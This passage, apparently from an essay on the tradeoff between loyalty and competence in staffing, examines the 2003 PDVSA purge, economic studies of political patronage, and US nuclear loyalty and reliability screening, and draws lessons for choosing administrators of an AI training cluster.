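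Sources also disagree on the size of the original workforce. OPIC and Rodríguez put it at 33,000, while Márquez gives 39,000. If 18,000 people left, PDVSA lost either 55 or 46 per cent of its employees.

Rodríguez denied that he had carried out a mass dismissal and said the employees had abandoned their posts. Vielma replied that he had stayed at work to keep part of the company running. He said Rodríguez fired him in person on 26 December for refusing to support action against the strikers. PDVSA announced many of the dismissals by printing names in newspapers. Vielma said more than 6,000 people never received any notice.

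The losses were heaviest among senior staff. According to Vielma, PDVSA fired 70 per cent of its executives, 55 per cent of its professional and technical staff and 22 per cent of other workers. The Christian Science Monitor also found that most of those dismissed by February were senior managers, scientists and economists. Vielma's percentages do not fit with the loss of 18,000 of 33,000 people unless almost everyone at PDVSA was a professional or an executive, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

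The government could have kept more of the workers it dismissed. In January PDVSA offered to rehire dismissed workers, but Juan Fernández, who led their organisation, refused. By February, when the strike had failed, Chávez no longer wanted them back, and the energy minister, Rafael Ramírez, would consider only people who had been ill or on leave during the strike. *Current situation of employees of the state oil company Petróleos de Venezuela*, a 2004 research note prepared for Canada's refugee board, describes these exchanges, along with frozen savings, evictions from company housing and an unofficial ban on hiring the best-known strikers for government jobs.

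### Restarting with half the staff

The government's replacements did better than the strikers had predicted. On 10 January the former executives said that PDVSA would need at least two months to recover half of its November output, and three to recover 90 per cent, even with the right people in the right jobs. In mid-February the government claimed output of 1.9 million barrels a day, and in March the strikers conceded about two million, well over half the November level.

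Retired employees made much of this possible. Some had to learn new computer systems while restarting the equipment. Ivan Hernández, the first director of the huge Paraguaná refinery, returned after a personal appeal from Chávez and worked 16-hour days for three months. He said he came back out of patriotism and cared more about the country than about Chávez. PDVSA also hired contract workers from the United States, Europe and Mexico.

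The Los Angeles Times found Paraguaná running with 55 per cent of its former workforce, but some groups had lost a much larger share of their staff. Only 5 of the 86 engineers who had managed daily operations remained, and the shipping section had gone from 70 people to 2. Hernández thought the old administrative departments had perhaps twice the staff they needed. José Vega, an engineer who had also come out of retirement, admitted that the refinery needed more professionals and warned that maintaining it would be harder than starting it.

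PDVSA and its critics argued about output for years afterwards. The news report *Venezuela oil production falls sharply* (2005) shows that they still disagreed widely more than two years after the strike.

| Date | PDVSA's claim, barrels a day | Its critics or outside analysts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | About 3 million | About 2 million | Los Angeles Times |
| December 2003 | 2.8 million | 2.5 to 2.6 million | Márquez |
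| October 2005 | 3.2 million | 2.6 to 2.7 million | *Venezuela oil production falls sharply* |

The best check on these claims is the report that PDVSA had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission because it had sold bonds to American investors. It lists average output of 3.09 million barrels a day in 2001, 2.66 million in 2002 and 2.45 million in 2003. The 2003 average includes January and February, when output was far below normal, so PDVSA must have pumped more than 2.45 million for much of the year. It also excludes some oil that belonged to foreign partners. Even so, the average is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that production had returned to about three million by March.

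### Who caused the damage

PDVSA put its losses from the strike at $12.8 billion, and Ramírez blamed saboteurs. According to BNamericas, he claimed that strikers had done more harm to the company's facilities than an occupying army would have. José Toro Hardy, a former PDVSA executive, said that the strikers had handed over the equipment undamaged and that untrained workers broke it when they tried to restart it.

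Some of the damage came from the shutdown itself, not from sabotage or incompetent replacements. About half of Venezuela's oil came from deposits of very thick crude, and many of those wells filled with sand when the pressure dropped. Ramón Espinasa, a former PDVSA economist, told The Christian Science Monitor that some fields should never have shut down and that many wells would need redrilling. Larry Goldstein, an American oil analyst, thought that Venezuela had permanently lost 400,000 barrels a day of production. If they were right, the strikers were responsible for serious damage even if they all left the equipment in good order.

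After the dismissals, one contractor told the Houston Chronicle (2003) that he used to repair 200 to 300 pumps a month but had received no work since February. Buyers complained of water in the oil, and other contractors reported sand in the wells and trouble maintaining pressure. Toro Hardy (2003) wrote in *PDVSA reduced to rubble* that poor management of gas injection, which maintains underground pressure, was damaging young fields in the east. He had lost a political fight with the people he was criticising, but the contractors' reports of pressure problems are consistent with his claim. Lack of money may have been as much to blame as lack of skill, since PDVSA had cut its 2003 budget by $2.7 billion.

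The accident figures are too poor to settle the argument, and there is no reliable count from before the strike to compare them with. Strikers counted 31 accidents from operational failures in the first six weeks, which Ramírez denied. One former executive was sure that incidents had risen by 1,000 per cent in a month, though he no longer had access to the plants. In July 2003 a valve ruptured at the El Palito refinery, which Chávez's cousin Asdrúbal ran, and the escaping gas killed two workers. PDVSA's managers answered that the old company had also had many spills and that international insurers had certified its safety, according to LatinNews' *PDVSA embarassed and embattled* (2003). Five months later Toro Hardy claimed that nobody wanted to insure PDVSA.

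### What the government gained

Chávez stayed in office, and PDVSA's staff never again held a strike on that scale. The Christian Science Monitor reported that he had handpicked the new managers and promised to spend more of the oil profits on social programmes. One director said that fighting poverty was now the company's first task. PDVSA also split its operations into eastern and western divisions, partly to move power away from Caracas, where opposition to Chávez was strong.

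Rodríguez said that PDVSA would pay the state $9.95 billion in dividends and taxes for 2003, almost as much as the $10.07 billion it had paid for 2002. Higher oil prices helped make up for the lost production. In August 2004 Chávez won the recall vote with 59 per cent, probably helped by his oil-funded social programmes.

The government might have got most of this with far fewer dismissals. To prevent another stoppage, it needed to replace the people who could cause one, such as senior managers, ship's pilots and system administrators. Most of the 18,000 had no such power. But nearly the whole workforce had joined the strike, and Chávez had reinstated rebellious managers in April 2002 and faced another walkout eight months later.

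### The lists of signers

A published list of petition signers soon let Chávez's supporters check the allegiance of people who had never worked for PDVSA. Between November 2002 and December 2003, the opposition organised three petitions against him, and about 4.7 million people signed at least one. Luis Tascón, a pro-Chávez legislator, published the signers' names on his website in what became known as the Tascón list. He said people could use it to find out whether someone had forged their signature.

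In 2004 someone turned the data into a computer program called Maisanta, which held records on 12.4 million registered voters. A user could type in a voter's identity card number and see whether the voter had signed the third petition, where they lived, and whether they used certain social programmes. Copies spread through government offices after Chávez won the recall vote.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, estimated that the signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points after the list came out. Their 2009 working paper describes the method in detail and gives a slightly larger fall in employment of 1.5 points.

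The national household survey recorded work and income but not whether a person had signed, so the researchers matched its respondents to voters in the Maisanta database by district, date of birth and sex. This gave them nearly 146,000 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. They compared the gap between signers and non-signers before and after the list came out. Signers had earned more to begin with, so a simple comparison of incomes in 2005 would have hidden the effect.

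The gap was fairly steady until 2004 and shifted in 2005, after Maisanta had spread. The best evidence that the list caused the change is that people who had signed the third petition, the only one Maisanta covered, lost about 9 per cent of their earnings, while those who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss. Signers also became less likely to hold government jobs and more likely to work without a formal contract or much security.

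Another possible explanation is that many signers were educated people in better-paid occupations, whose earnings might have fallen for unrelated reasons. Hsieh and colleagues looked at non-signers with the same education or in the same occupations and found no clear fall in their earnings. However, the timing is less clear than the main result suggests, because signers of the third petition had already lost about 3 per cent in 2003 and 2004, and informal work among signers had risen by then. The Tascón list was online during those years and may explain the early losses, but there may be another cause.

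An average fall of 5 per cent across all signers could mean that most lost nothing while a minority lost their jobs or careers. In a 2008 survey by Hsieh and colleagues, about a quarter of people who had changed jobs because of a layoff said they had lost the old job because of their political opinions.

### Output over two decades

In May 2003 Rodríguez announced a plan to produce 5.1 million barrels a day by 2008 (Fletcher, *Venezuelan officials say they have program to improve PDVSA*, 2003). In 2008 Venezuela was producing about 2.6 million, according to a US embassy cable (Scoop, *Venezuelan Key Resources and Critical*). By October 2026 the official figure was 1.224 million, compared with 3.1 million in 1998 (Infobae, *La producción petrolera de Venezuela mantiene el crecimiento*, 2026). Independent estimates put October's output at 1.158 million (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Oil Exports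 Fall to 9-Month Low*, 2026).

The timing limits how much of this collapse the dismissals can explain. Output fell by about half a million barrels a day between 2001 and 2008, and by nearly 1.4 million more by October 2026. So only about a quarter of the decline came in the years when the loss of staff should have been felt most directly, and some of that was output lost from wells damaged by the strike. The comparison is rough because the sources differ in which oil they include.

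Underinvestment had begun by the time of the purge. PDVSA was operating fewer than 40 drilling rigs in April 2003, down from 120 four years earlier. Old oil fields decline unless the operator keeps drilling and injecting gas or water, so diverting money from maintenance to social programmes was bound to reduce output eventually. The purge made it easier to divert the money because it removed the managers most likely to object. In 2007 Chávez took majority ownership and control of projects run by foreign companies such as ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *What Remains of Venezuela's Bilateral Investment Treaty Network*. Venezuela lost foreign capital and more skilled staff as a result.

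High oil prices hid these problems until 2014, because Venezuela could earn more money from less oil. Prices then fell by more than half, and PDVSA struggled to pay its suppliers. Output was about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015 and had dropped below two million by the time the United States restricted lending to PDVSA in August 2017. The collapse therefore began before the sanctions, but they made it much worse. In January 2019 the United States cut PDVSA off from its largest market, and in 2020, when the pandemic also reduced demand, output averaged about half a million barrels a day. Production rose later, as the United States let Chevron resume work and eased other restrictions.

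The worst accident was in August 2012, when a gas leak exploded at Amuay, part of the Paraguaná complex, and killed more than 40 people. The government blamed sabotage, and its critics blamed neglected maintenance. The explosion happened nearly ten years after the dismissals, too long to trace it to the people who had left, but it suggests Vega was right to worry more about maintaining the refinery than about starting it.

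American forces captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and Venezuela has since opened its oil industry to foreign investors. Perfil's *Venezuela necesita que sus expatriados petroleros regresen a casa* cites estimates that rebuilding the industry would cost about $100 billion. Companies are trying to persuade oil workers to return from abroad, though PDVSA pays about $500 a month, including benefits. Many of these workers left long after 2003, so the shortage of skilled people is also a result of later poverty and repression. One of them, Juan Álvarez, kept his job through the purge and emigrated in 2019 after 18 years at the company.

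A return may come too late for the workers PDVSA dismissed in 2003, since an engineer who was 35 then would now be nearly 60. In February 2026 some of them met in the oil town of Cabimas to begin a census of their former colleagues, according to Aporrea's *Inician censo para reincorporar a trabajadores petroleros despedidos en Zulia* (2026). They sorted them into those still able to work, those too old or ill, and those who had died.

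## What choosing staff for loyalty costs

When the strike at PDVSA failed, Chávez gave up half of an able workforce to get one that would not turn on him. Many rulers and some employers have made a similar choice. Economists have modeled when this makes sense and measured what happened to tax revenue, exam results and share prices when staff were chosen or removed for reasons other than ability.

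### Why able subordinates are dangerous

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published the best-known model, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, in 2011. In it, a ruler chooses a vizier, or chief minister. An enemy then plots to overthrow the ruler and offers the vizier a reward for joining. The enemy may be too weak to win, and a vizier who joins a failed plot can expect to die. Competence means the ability to tell strong enemies from weak ones. The ruler needs a vizier with that ability, but it also helps the vizier judge when betraying the ruler is likely to succeed.

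Suppose that half of all plots against a ruler have a 90 per cent chance of success and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, and that a vizier will join a plot only if its chance is better than 60 per cent. A vizier who can tell the plots apart will join every one that has a 90 per cent chance. A vizier who cannot tell them apart puts each one's chance at 50 per cent, so he always stays loyal, though he may be no more devoted to the ruler.

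A secure ruler can safely appoint an able vizier, because strong enemies rarely appear and the vizier seldom has a reason to betray him. A ruler who faces many strong enemies has more to fear from an able vizier, so he picks a less able one. Rewards and punishments only partly solve the problem, because the vizier may doubt that the ruler will keep a promise to reward him, and a ruler who has fallen cannot punish anyone.

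*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) argues that competent subordinates tend to be less loyal because they have better options elsewhere. A talented official can expect a job from the ruler's successor, while an official whom no other ruler would hire has a strong reason to keep the current one in power. By this reasoning, researchers at AI companies are hard to keep loyal because rival companies are eager to hire them.

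Neither model can predict how often real subordinates will betray their superiors. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the vizier model's two authors, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates or forecasts. The basic idea still applies to computer systems, because an engineer who understands the monitoring well enough to repair it also knows which thefts it would miss.

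### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An employer needs one administrator for a valuable system. A competent candidate would yield 100 a year and a loyal one 70, and betrayal by either would lose the employer 500. The loyal candidate has a 1 per cent chance of betraying the employer in any year, so the expected loss is 5 and the expected net yield is 65. The competent candidate is also worth 65 if their annual chance of betrayal is 7 per cent, because the expected loss is then 35.

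If the competent candidate has a 5 per cent chance of betraying the employer, that candidate is worth 75 and is a better choice than the loyal one, who is worth 65. At 10 per cent, the competent candidate is worth only 50, and the loyal one is the better choice. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a few points, so the employer may end up choosing out of fear. An employer who guesses 10 per cent when the true figure is 3 per cent will hire the loyal candidate and turn away a competent one worth 85.

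The break-even point is 1 per cent plus the gap in output (30) divided by the loss from betrayal, so it falls as that loss grows.

| Cost of betrayal | Value of the loyal administrator | Break-even chance of betrayal for the competent one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 31% |
| 500 | 65 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 10,000 | −30 | 1.3% |

The table keeps output fixed while the loss from betrayal rises. If a system becomes twice as valuable in every respect, so that the candidates yield 200 and 140 and the loss from betrayal is 1,000, the break-even point stays at 7 per cent. A more valuable system therefore strengthens the case for the loyal candidate only if the harm from betrayal grows faster than the benefit of skill. That is plausible for a training cluster, because a better administrator may prevent some days of lost work, but a thief can copy the product of many months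 at once.

In the last row, even the loyal administrator is a net loss to the employer, as is the case whenever betrayal costs more than 7,000. The employer would do better not to give one person so much power. If two competent administrators each have a 7 per cent chance of betraying the employer, and they decide independently, the chance that both will do so is about 0.5 per cent. Under two-person control, they would be safer than the loyal administrator working alone. However, they might collude, and the employer has to pay them both.

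### Governors with friends in London

These costs are hard to measure outside a model because rulers do not hand out jobs at random. A governor with powerful friends may also be unusually able or unusually idle. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) addressed this problem using the records of the British Colonial Office, which oversaw most of Britain's colonies. His data cover 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, appointed governors at his own discretion. A reform that year gave an independent board oversight of appointments.

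Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if the two had common ancestors, both held hereditary titles, both had attended Eton, or both had been to Oxford or Cambridge. Governors served six-year terms, but ministers lasted about three years on average, so a governor could gain or lose a connection mid-term because of an election in Britain. This let Xu compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a connection to the minister.

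Before 1930, governors raised 4 per cent less revenue a year when they were connected. While connected, they also cut special spending on tax collection by about 9 per cent and on public works by about 11 per cent. They earned about 10 per cent more in those years because ministers moved them to larger colonies that paid better. The gaps in revenue and pay disappeared after the reform. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the final article for Microeconomic Insights, attributes most of the lost revenue to tax exemptions for the settler elite.

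Since the comparison follows the same person, the loss of 4 per cent cannot come from appointing less able people. More likely, governors with a protector had less reason to resist local pressure or work hard. Xu also estimated the effect with poorer selection included, using the six-year rotation to predict when posts would fall vacant. In this estimate, each extra year under a connected appointee reduced a colony's revenue growth over the posting by 13 percentage points. This much larger figure depends on more assumptions.

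The main result depends on a fairly small group, because only 15 per cent of the 729 appointments included a change in connection. Attending the same school is also a poor measure of loyalty. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that favoured subordinates serve their patron better. The Colonial Office wanted its colonies to pay their own way, and connected governors did less to achieve this.

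However, Xu cites research on China in which officials with ties to the Communist Party's Central Committee performed better than others. He suggests that China differs from the Colonial Office in how officials win promotion. In the Colonial Office, a patron could make up for poor results, but when an official needs both a patron and good results, having a patron makes hard work more worthwhile.

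### When staff leave with the politicians

A new mayor in Brazil can replace much of a town's staff, whereas a new minister in London might replace a few governors. About 60 per cent of the headmasters in Brazil's municipal schools are political appointees of the mayor's office, and about a third of the teachers work on contracts without job security. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) compares what happened to these schools after the 2008 and 2012 elections in towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost and towns where it narrowly won. Comparing all towns would have been misleading, because voters are more likely to remove a mayor whose services are already getting worse.

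In Brazilian towns where the ruling party had changed, the share of headmasters replaced one year later was 28 percentage points higher than in towns where it had not, and the share of teachers replaced was 11 points higher. Test scores were lower by about 0.08 standard deviations among fourth-graders and 0.05 among eighth-graders, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. Akhtari and colleagues estimate that the loss is about a third of the gain that successful reforms, such as smaller classes, can produce.

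These averages include schools where nobody left. If the whole loss fell on schools that changed headmaster because of the election, scores in those schools would have dropped by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The effect of changing headmasters alone was probably smaller, because teachers changed as well.

In the same towns, schools that the mayor did not control had no unusual turnover and no fall in scores, so a local recession or a rise in crime cannot be the explanation. A lack of money cannot explain it either, since education's share of the budget rose for a time. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but Akhtari and colleagues found that this accounted for only part of the damage. Staff also reported fewer school programmes, less training and less cooperation with colleagues. Replacing so many people would probably have done some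 harm even if the newcomers had been just as good. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

Post offices are closer to the work of running a technical system, because their errors are easy to count. In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2022) followed more than 2,700 American cities between 1875 and 1905, as a reform that limited political hiring gradually reached more of them. Reformed post offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs and handled more mail per worker. In another version of the study, Aneja and Xu found the largest improvements in election years, when unreformed offices were most likely to lose experienced staff and the reform reduced turnover.

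### German firms that lost their Jewish managers

Senior managers of a large company are harder to replace than most postal workers and teachers. After the Nazis took power in 1933, German companies forced out managers of Jewish origin. This was racial persecution, not a test of loyalty. But the managers were not removed because of their performance, so what happened to the firms afterwards is better evidence of how much capable people matter than ordinary dismissals would be.

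*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) found that firms that lost Jewish managers had lasting falls in share prices, dividends and returns on assets. The total market value of firms listed in Berlin fell by an amount equal to about 1.8 per cent of Germany's gross national product, according to a calculation that Huber and colleagues described in an earlier version as "back-of-the-envelope". This figure is a loss in share value, not a fall in national output.

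The managers who mattered most were highly educated or linked their firm to other companies. Investors might have marked down these firms for other reasons, such as a fear that the government would harass them, but a general fear of harassment would not explain that pattern. The finding about links is relevant to technical teams, where a person's value may lie partly in knowing whom to call at a supplier. An employer cannot make twenty years of acquaintance with the right people a job requirement, as it can with a degree.

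### The case for political appointees

Critics of patronage usually argue that politicians choose worse people, who then work less hard. *How Patronage Delivers* (Toral, 2023) argues that personal connections can also help. A headmaster who knows the mayor can ask directly for repairs or money. The mayor can find out more easily what is happening in the school, trusts the headmaster more, and can dismiss him or her for performing badly. The mayor may have less leverage over career officials with secure jobs.

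Toral tested this argument on Brazilian municipal governments, the same level of government that Akhtari and colleagues studied. He used two natural experiments, where circumstances had sorted people into comparable groups, along with two surveys and in-depth interviews. He found that connections improve some aspects of government and damage others, effects he describes as "countervailing".

His argument is compatible with the fall in test scores. Akhtari and colleagues compared towns that changed their ruling party with towns that did not, and did not compare political appointees with career staff. An appointee may work well with the mayor who chose him and become useless to the next one. A leader who stays in power for years could then benefit from loyal staff, and the school or agency would suffer most of the harm when the leader left.

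An administrator who is easy to dismiss is more responsive to demands, both reasonable and unreasonable. If the head of an AI company wanted to misuse its cluster, an administrator who owed their job to that person would be a poor safeguard.

### From schools and colonies to a small technical team

The finding most likely to apply to a training cluster is that replacing many people at once does harm. This happened in schools and post offices, where newcomers could learn the work fairly quickly, and cluster staff have more to learn. A company can avoid much of the harm by replacing people one at a time and having each newcomer work beside the person who is leaving. The Brazilian mayors rarely had time for that, and Rodríguez had none at PDVSA. Xu's result about protection is also likely to apply, because an administrator whose friendship with the chief executive makes up for poor work has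 the same reason to put in less effort as a governor with a friend in London.

The sizes of these effects do not transfer to small teams. The 4 per cent loss of revenue is an average over many colonies and years, and a colony with a bad governor still collected taxes. In a team of five, losing the only person who understands the storage system could have almost no effect or stop the work for a week, and an average from thousands of schools can't be used to predict which.

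The supply of candidates also matters more for a small specialised team. If hundreds of people could do a job equally well, an employer can reject half of them for doubtful loyalty and lose very little. But if only ten could do it, and half of them fail a loyalty test that has nothing to do with skill, there is an even chance that the test rules out the best one.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about betrayal. Tax revenue, test scores, delivery errors and share prices measure ordinary performance. In the worked example, they help to estimate the 30 that an employer gives up by choosing the loyal administrator. They are almost no help in estimating the loss of 500 from a betrayal, or in checking whether the loyal administrator's risk is really 1 per cent rather than the 7 per cent for anyone else. If screening for loyalty does not reduce that risk, the employer gives up the 30 without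 being any safer from betrayal.

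## Screening in the US nuclear weapons programme

In 1947 the US government began to investigate the loyalty of every civilian it hired. The main fear was Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb during the war, though he did not confess until 1950. Investigators looked at the organisations people had joined, the causes they had supported and who their friends were. People who work with American nuclear weapons still have to pass a check on their allegiance, but most of the yearly effort now goes into assessing whether they are sober, healthy and dependable enough for the work.

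### The loyalty orders of 1947 and 1953

Under *Executive Order 9835*, which President Harry Truman signed in March 1947, investigators searched the files of the FBI, the armed forces, local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and questioned schools and former employers. The Attorney General listed organisations he considered totalitarian, communist or subversive. "Sympathetic association" with one of them could count against an employee who had never joined it. An accused employee could bring a lawyer to a hearing before a board from the same department. The employee could then appeal to the department's head and to a central Loyalty Review Board, which could only advise. Investigators could withhold informants' names, so employees might never learn who had accused them.

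The government made it easier to dismiss employees in 1951 and again in 1953. In 1947 a department needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone was disloyal. *Executive Order 10241* lowered this in 1951 to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty. President Dwight Eisenhower's *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (1953) then required that keeping someone in a job be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". A loyal employee could fail that test by drinking heavily, having an illness that affected judgement, or being open to blackmail.

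Eisenhower's order already included reliability screening. Departments had to match the depth of an investigation to the harm someone in the post could do. But department heads also had to suspend people immediately if they thought security required it, and the Loyalty Review Board stopped accepting new appeals. Judging conduct was also not necessarily fairer than judging opinions. The order listed "sexual perversion" among its concerns, and officials used it to force thousands of gay men and lesbians out of government.

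The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes an estimate that the government screened more than five million workers between 1947 and 1956 and dismissed 2,700 of them, about one in 1,850, while another 12,000 resigned. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) explains that the totals are uncertain because most of the investigative files no longer exist. It also cites the historian Landon Storrs, who adds 750 dismissed military personnel and 5,400 contract workers, mostly in port security. Nobody can say how many of these people were spies. Someone who resigned during an investigation may have been guilty, but may equally have been frightened or disgusted.

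### The suspensions at Fort Monmouth

The Army's Signal Corps developed radar and other electronics at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey. Julius Rosenberg worked for the Signal Corps during the Second World War, and the government executed him in June 1953 for conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union. In Moment's *The Other Rosenbergs* (2011), the historian David Oshinsky calls Rosenberg's hiring an enormous security breach and says wartime security at Monmouth amounted to assuming that people were loyal.

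Senator Joseph McCarthy began investigating Fort Monmouth in August 1953. He got most of the publicity, but Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace* reported that the Signal Corps had already suspended 33 employees for its own reasons, and that McCarthy had called only one of them to testify. Robert Stevens, the Army's civilian head, said the Army had found nothing relating to espionage.

The Army eventually suspended 42 people, mostly engineers. Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth* says the grounds included attending a benefit rally for Russian children and belonging to a union branch that officials thought subversive. It also says that 40 of the 42 got their jobs back and the other two resigned. *McCarthy's Conduct of Fort Monmouth Hearings Hit in Bar Report*, from the Jewish news agency JTA, says that 38 of the 42 were Jews and that the Army had by then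 reinstated "all but a handful". The number of suspensions understates the harm, because The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly* reports that in April 1954 another 24 employees had lost their clearances but not their jobs. A Yale instructor who had studied the cases said these employees formed "a so-called leper colony".

The Army could not sustain its case against about 95 per cent of the people it had suspended, although reinstatement does not prove that all 40 were harmless. Communist ties had been a real but weak clue in the 1940s. The Army had dismissed both Rosenberg and Joel Barr, another member of his spy ring, after discovering that they belonged to the Communist Party. Barr then went to work on radar for a private contractor, so his dismissal did not keep him away from military secrets. But tens of thousands of Americans had belonged to the party,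 and historians have identified only a few hundred who helped Soviet intelligence. Attendance at a benefit rally was much weaker evidence than party membership.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme. In December 1953 the commission's general manager suspended his clearance in a letter of charges, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953), citing Eisenhower's order. The American Physical Society's *Oppenheimer's Security Clearance Revoked* summarises the charges as associating with Communists, delaying naming Soviet agents and opposing building the hydrogen bomb. The last charge concerned advice the government had asked him to give.

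A three-member board led by Gordon Gray heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal and unusually discreet, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) voted four to one to deny him access. Lewis Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion. Thomas Murray agreed with the result in a separate opinion and was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal.

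The law required the commissioners to consider "character, associations, and loyalty", so a loyal person could fail on either of the other two. A majority of the Atomic Energy Commission found "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and gave six examples. The most serious concerned his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had passed on a request for technical information for the Soviet Union in late 1942 or early 1943. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited eight months to report the approach. He then gave an Army intelligence officer an invented account and withheld Chevalier's name for nearly four more months. He admitted under oath that his silence had impeded an espionage investigation. He stayed friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953.

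The Atomic Energy Commission's majority wrote that Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb had carried no weight in its decision to deny him clearance. Yet the fifth example it gave of his lack of candour came from the debate over the bomb. Oppenheimer had called his advisory committee "surprisingly unanimous" against taking the lead in developing it, and his report left out a letter from an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, who could not bring himself to oppose it. Probably no one would have examined that letter so closely if Oppenheimer had supported the bomb.

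Henry Smyth, a physicist, cast the only vote for Oppenheimer. In his *Dissenting Opinion of Henry de Wolf Smyth* (1954), he argued that the commissioners had to decide only whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, deliberately or by accident, and that his character and associations mattered only as evidence of that risk. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer's movements and checked his mail and telephone calls for much of the previous eleven years, and nothing in the record suggested that he had ever divulged a secret. Smyth called the lie about Chevalier inexcusable but found nothing similar in the years since. He thought the evidence for the other charges was thin, noting, for example, that Oppenheimer had himself handed over the files that contained Seaborg's letter.

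Smyth did not fully answer the majority's valid point that an insider can harm security without leaking anything, by hiding an approach that a foreign agent might repeat with someone else. But Smyth had the better argument about the future, because eleven years of observed conduct are better evidence of what a person will do next than one episode in 1943. The government had also known about the false story since 1946, and the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

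Zuckert (1954) wrote in *Statement by Commissioner Zuckert* that no single factor was decisive for him, and that neither the early Communist associations nor the Chevalier incident would have persuaded him alone. Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but investigators who study fifteen years of anyone's life will find contradictions and unwise meetings, and how many they find depends partly on how hard they look.

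In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. The FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, and the government had withheld evidence from them that it let the board read. The annulment concerned the fairness of the process, so it does not settle whether Smyth or the majority was right about how much weight the lie to Army intelligence should have carried.

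### From clearance to certification

The government dismantled the loyalty programme slowly. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited summary dismissals under the 1953 order to posts that affect national security, and in 1974 President Richard Nixon abolished the Attorney General's list. A later White House order, *Access to Classified Information*, keeps the programme's main phrase, requiring each employee's access to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and adds a need-to-know limit.

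Allegiance to the United States is still the first of the government's thirteen guidelines for granting clearances. That guideline now concerns acts such as espionage, sabotage and support for overthrowing the government by force, so attending a rally should not be enough to disqualify someone. Foreign ties come next, and most of the other guidelines concern reliability.

The most dangerous work requires more than a clearance. In 2004 the Department of Energy, which makes and maintains nuclear warheads, merged two older schemes into the Human Reliability Program. According to the department's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), the scheme covers people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices, facilities and programmes. They first need a "Q" clearance, the department's highest, for which foreign scientists at its laboratories are generally ineligible.

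A supervisor reviews the person's conduct at work, and medical staff assess their physical and mental health. A manager then weighs both reports and the results of drug and alcohol tests, and recommends for or against certification, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*. Finally, a security specialist reviews the personnel file. The department repeats all four steps every year. The current regulation, on the eCFR website, also requires random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months and bars anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years. People in some posts must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph.

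The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the armed forces' own scheme. A "certifying official", normally the unit's commander, decides whether to certify someone, according to Colón-Francia and Fortner's *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (2014). The official considers the person's clearance, health, service record and interview, and keeps monitoring them after certification. The standards also apply off duty. Someone whose background investigation is out of date can work under an interim certification with limited duties once a new investigation has begun, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025).

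Most workers at civil nuclear power plants need no government clearance, but federal rules require the company that runs the plant to check identity, employment, credit and criminal records and arrange a psychological assessment before giving anyone unescorted access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR Part 26 FINAL supporting statement 2024 renewal* (2024) describes the records that companies must keep on drug and alcohol tests, working hours and fatigue. Limits on working hours apply to everyone with certain safety and security duties, because even loyal, healthy workers can make dangerous mistakes when they are tired.

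| | Energy Department | Armed forces | Civil power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | People with unescorted access to nuclear explosives, certain materials and facilities | People with nuclear weapons duties | People with unescorted access to the plant |
| How often the checks recur | Full review every year, with random tests | Continuous observation | Continuous observation, random tests, and new record checks every three or five years |
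| Who can suspend access | Supervisor or manager | Certifying official | The company |
| How a person can challenge the decision | Reconsideration by a manager, or a hearing | Review by a more senior official, or a later request for reinstatement | Review by a manager who took no part in the decision |

### Losing and regaining certification

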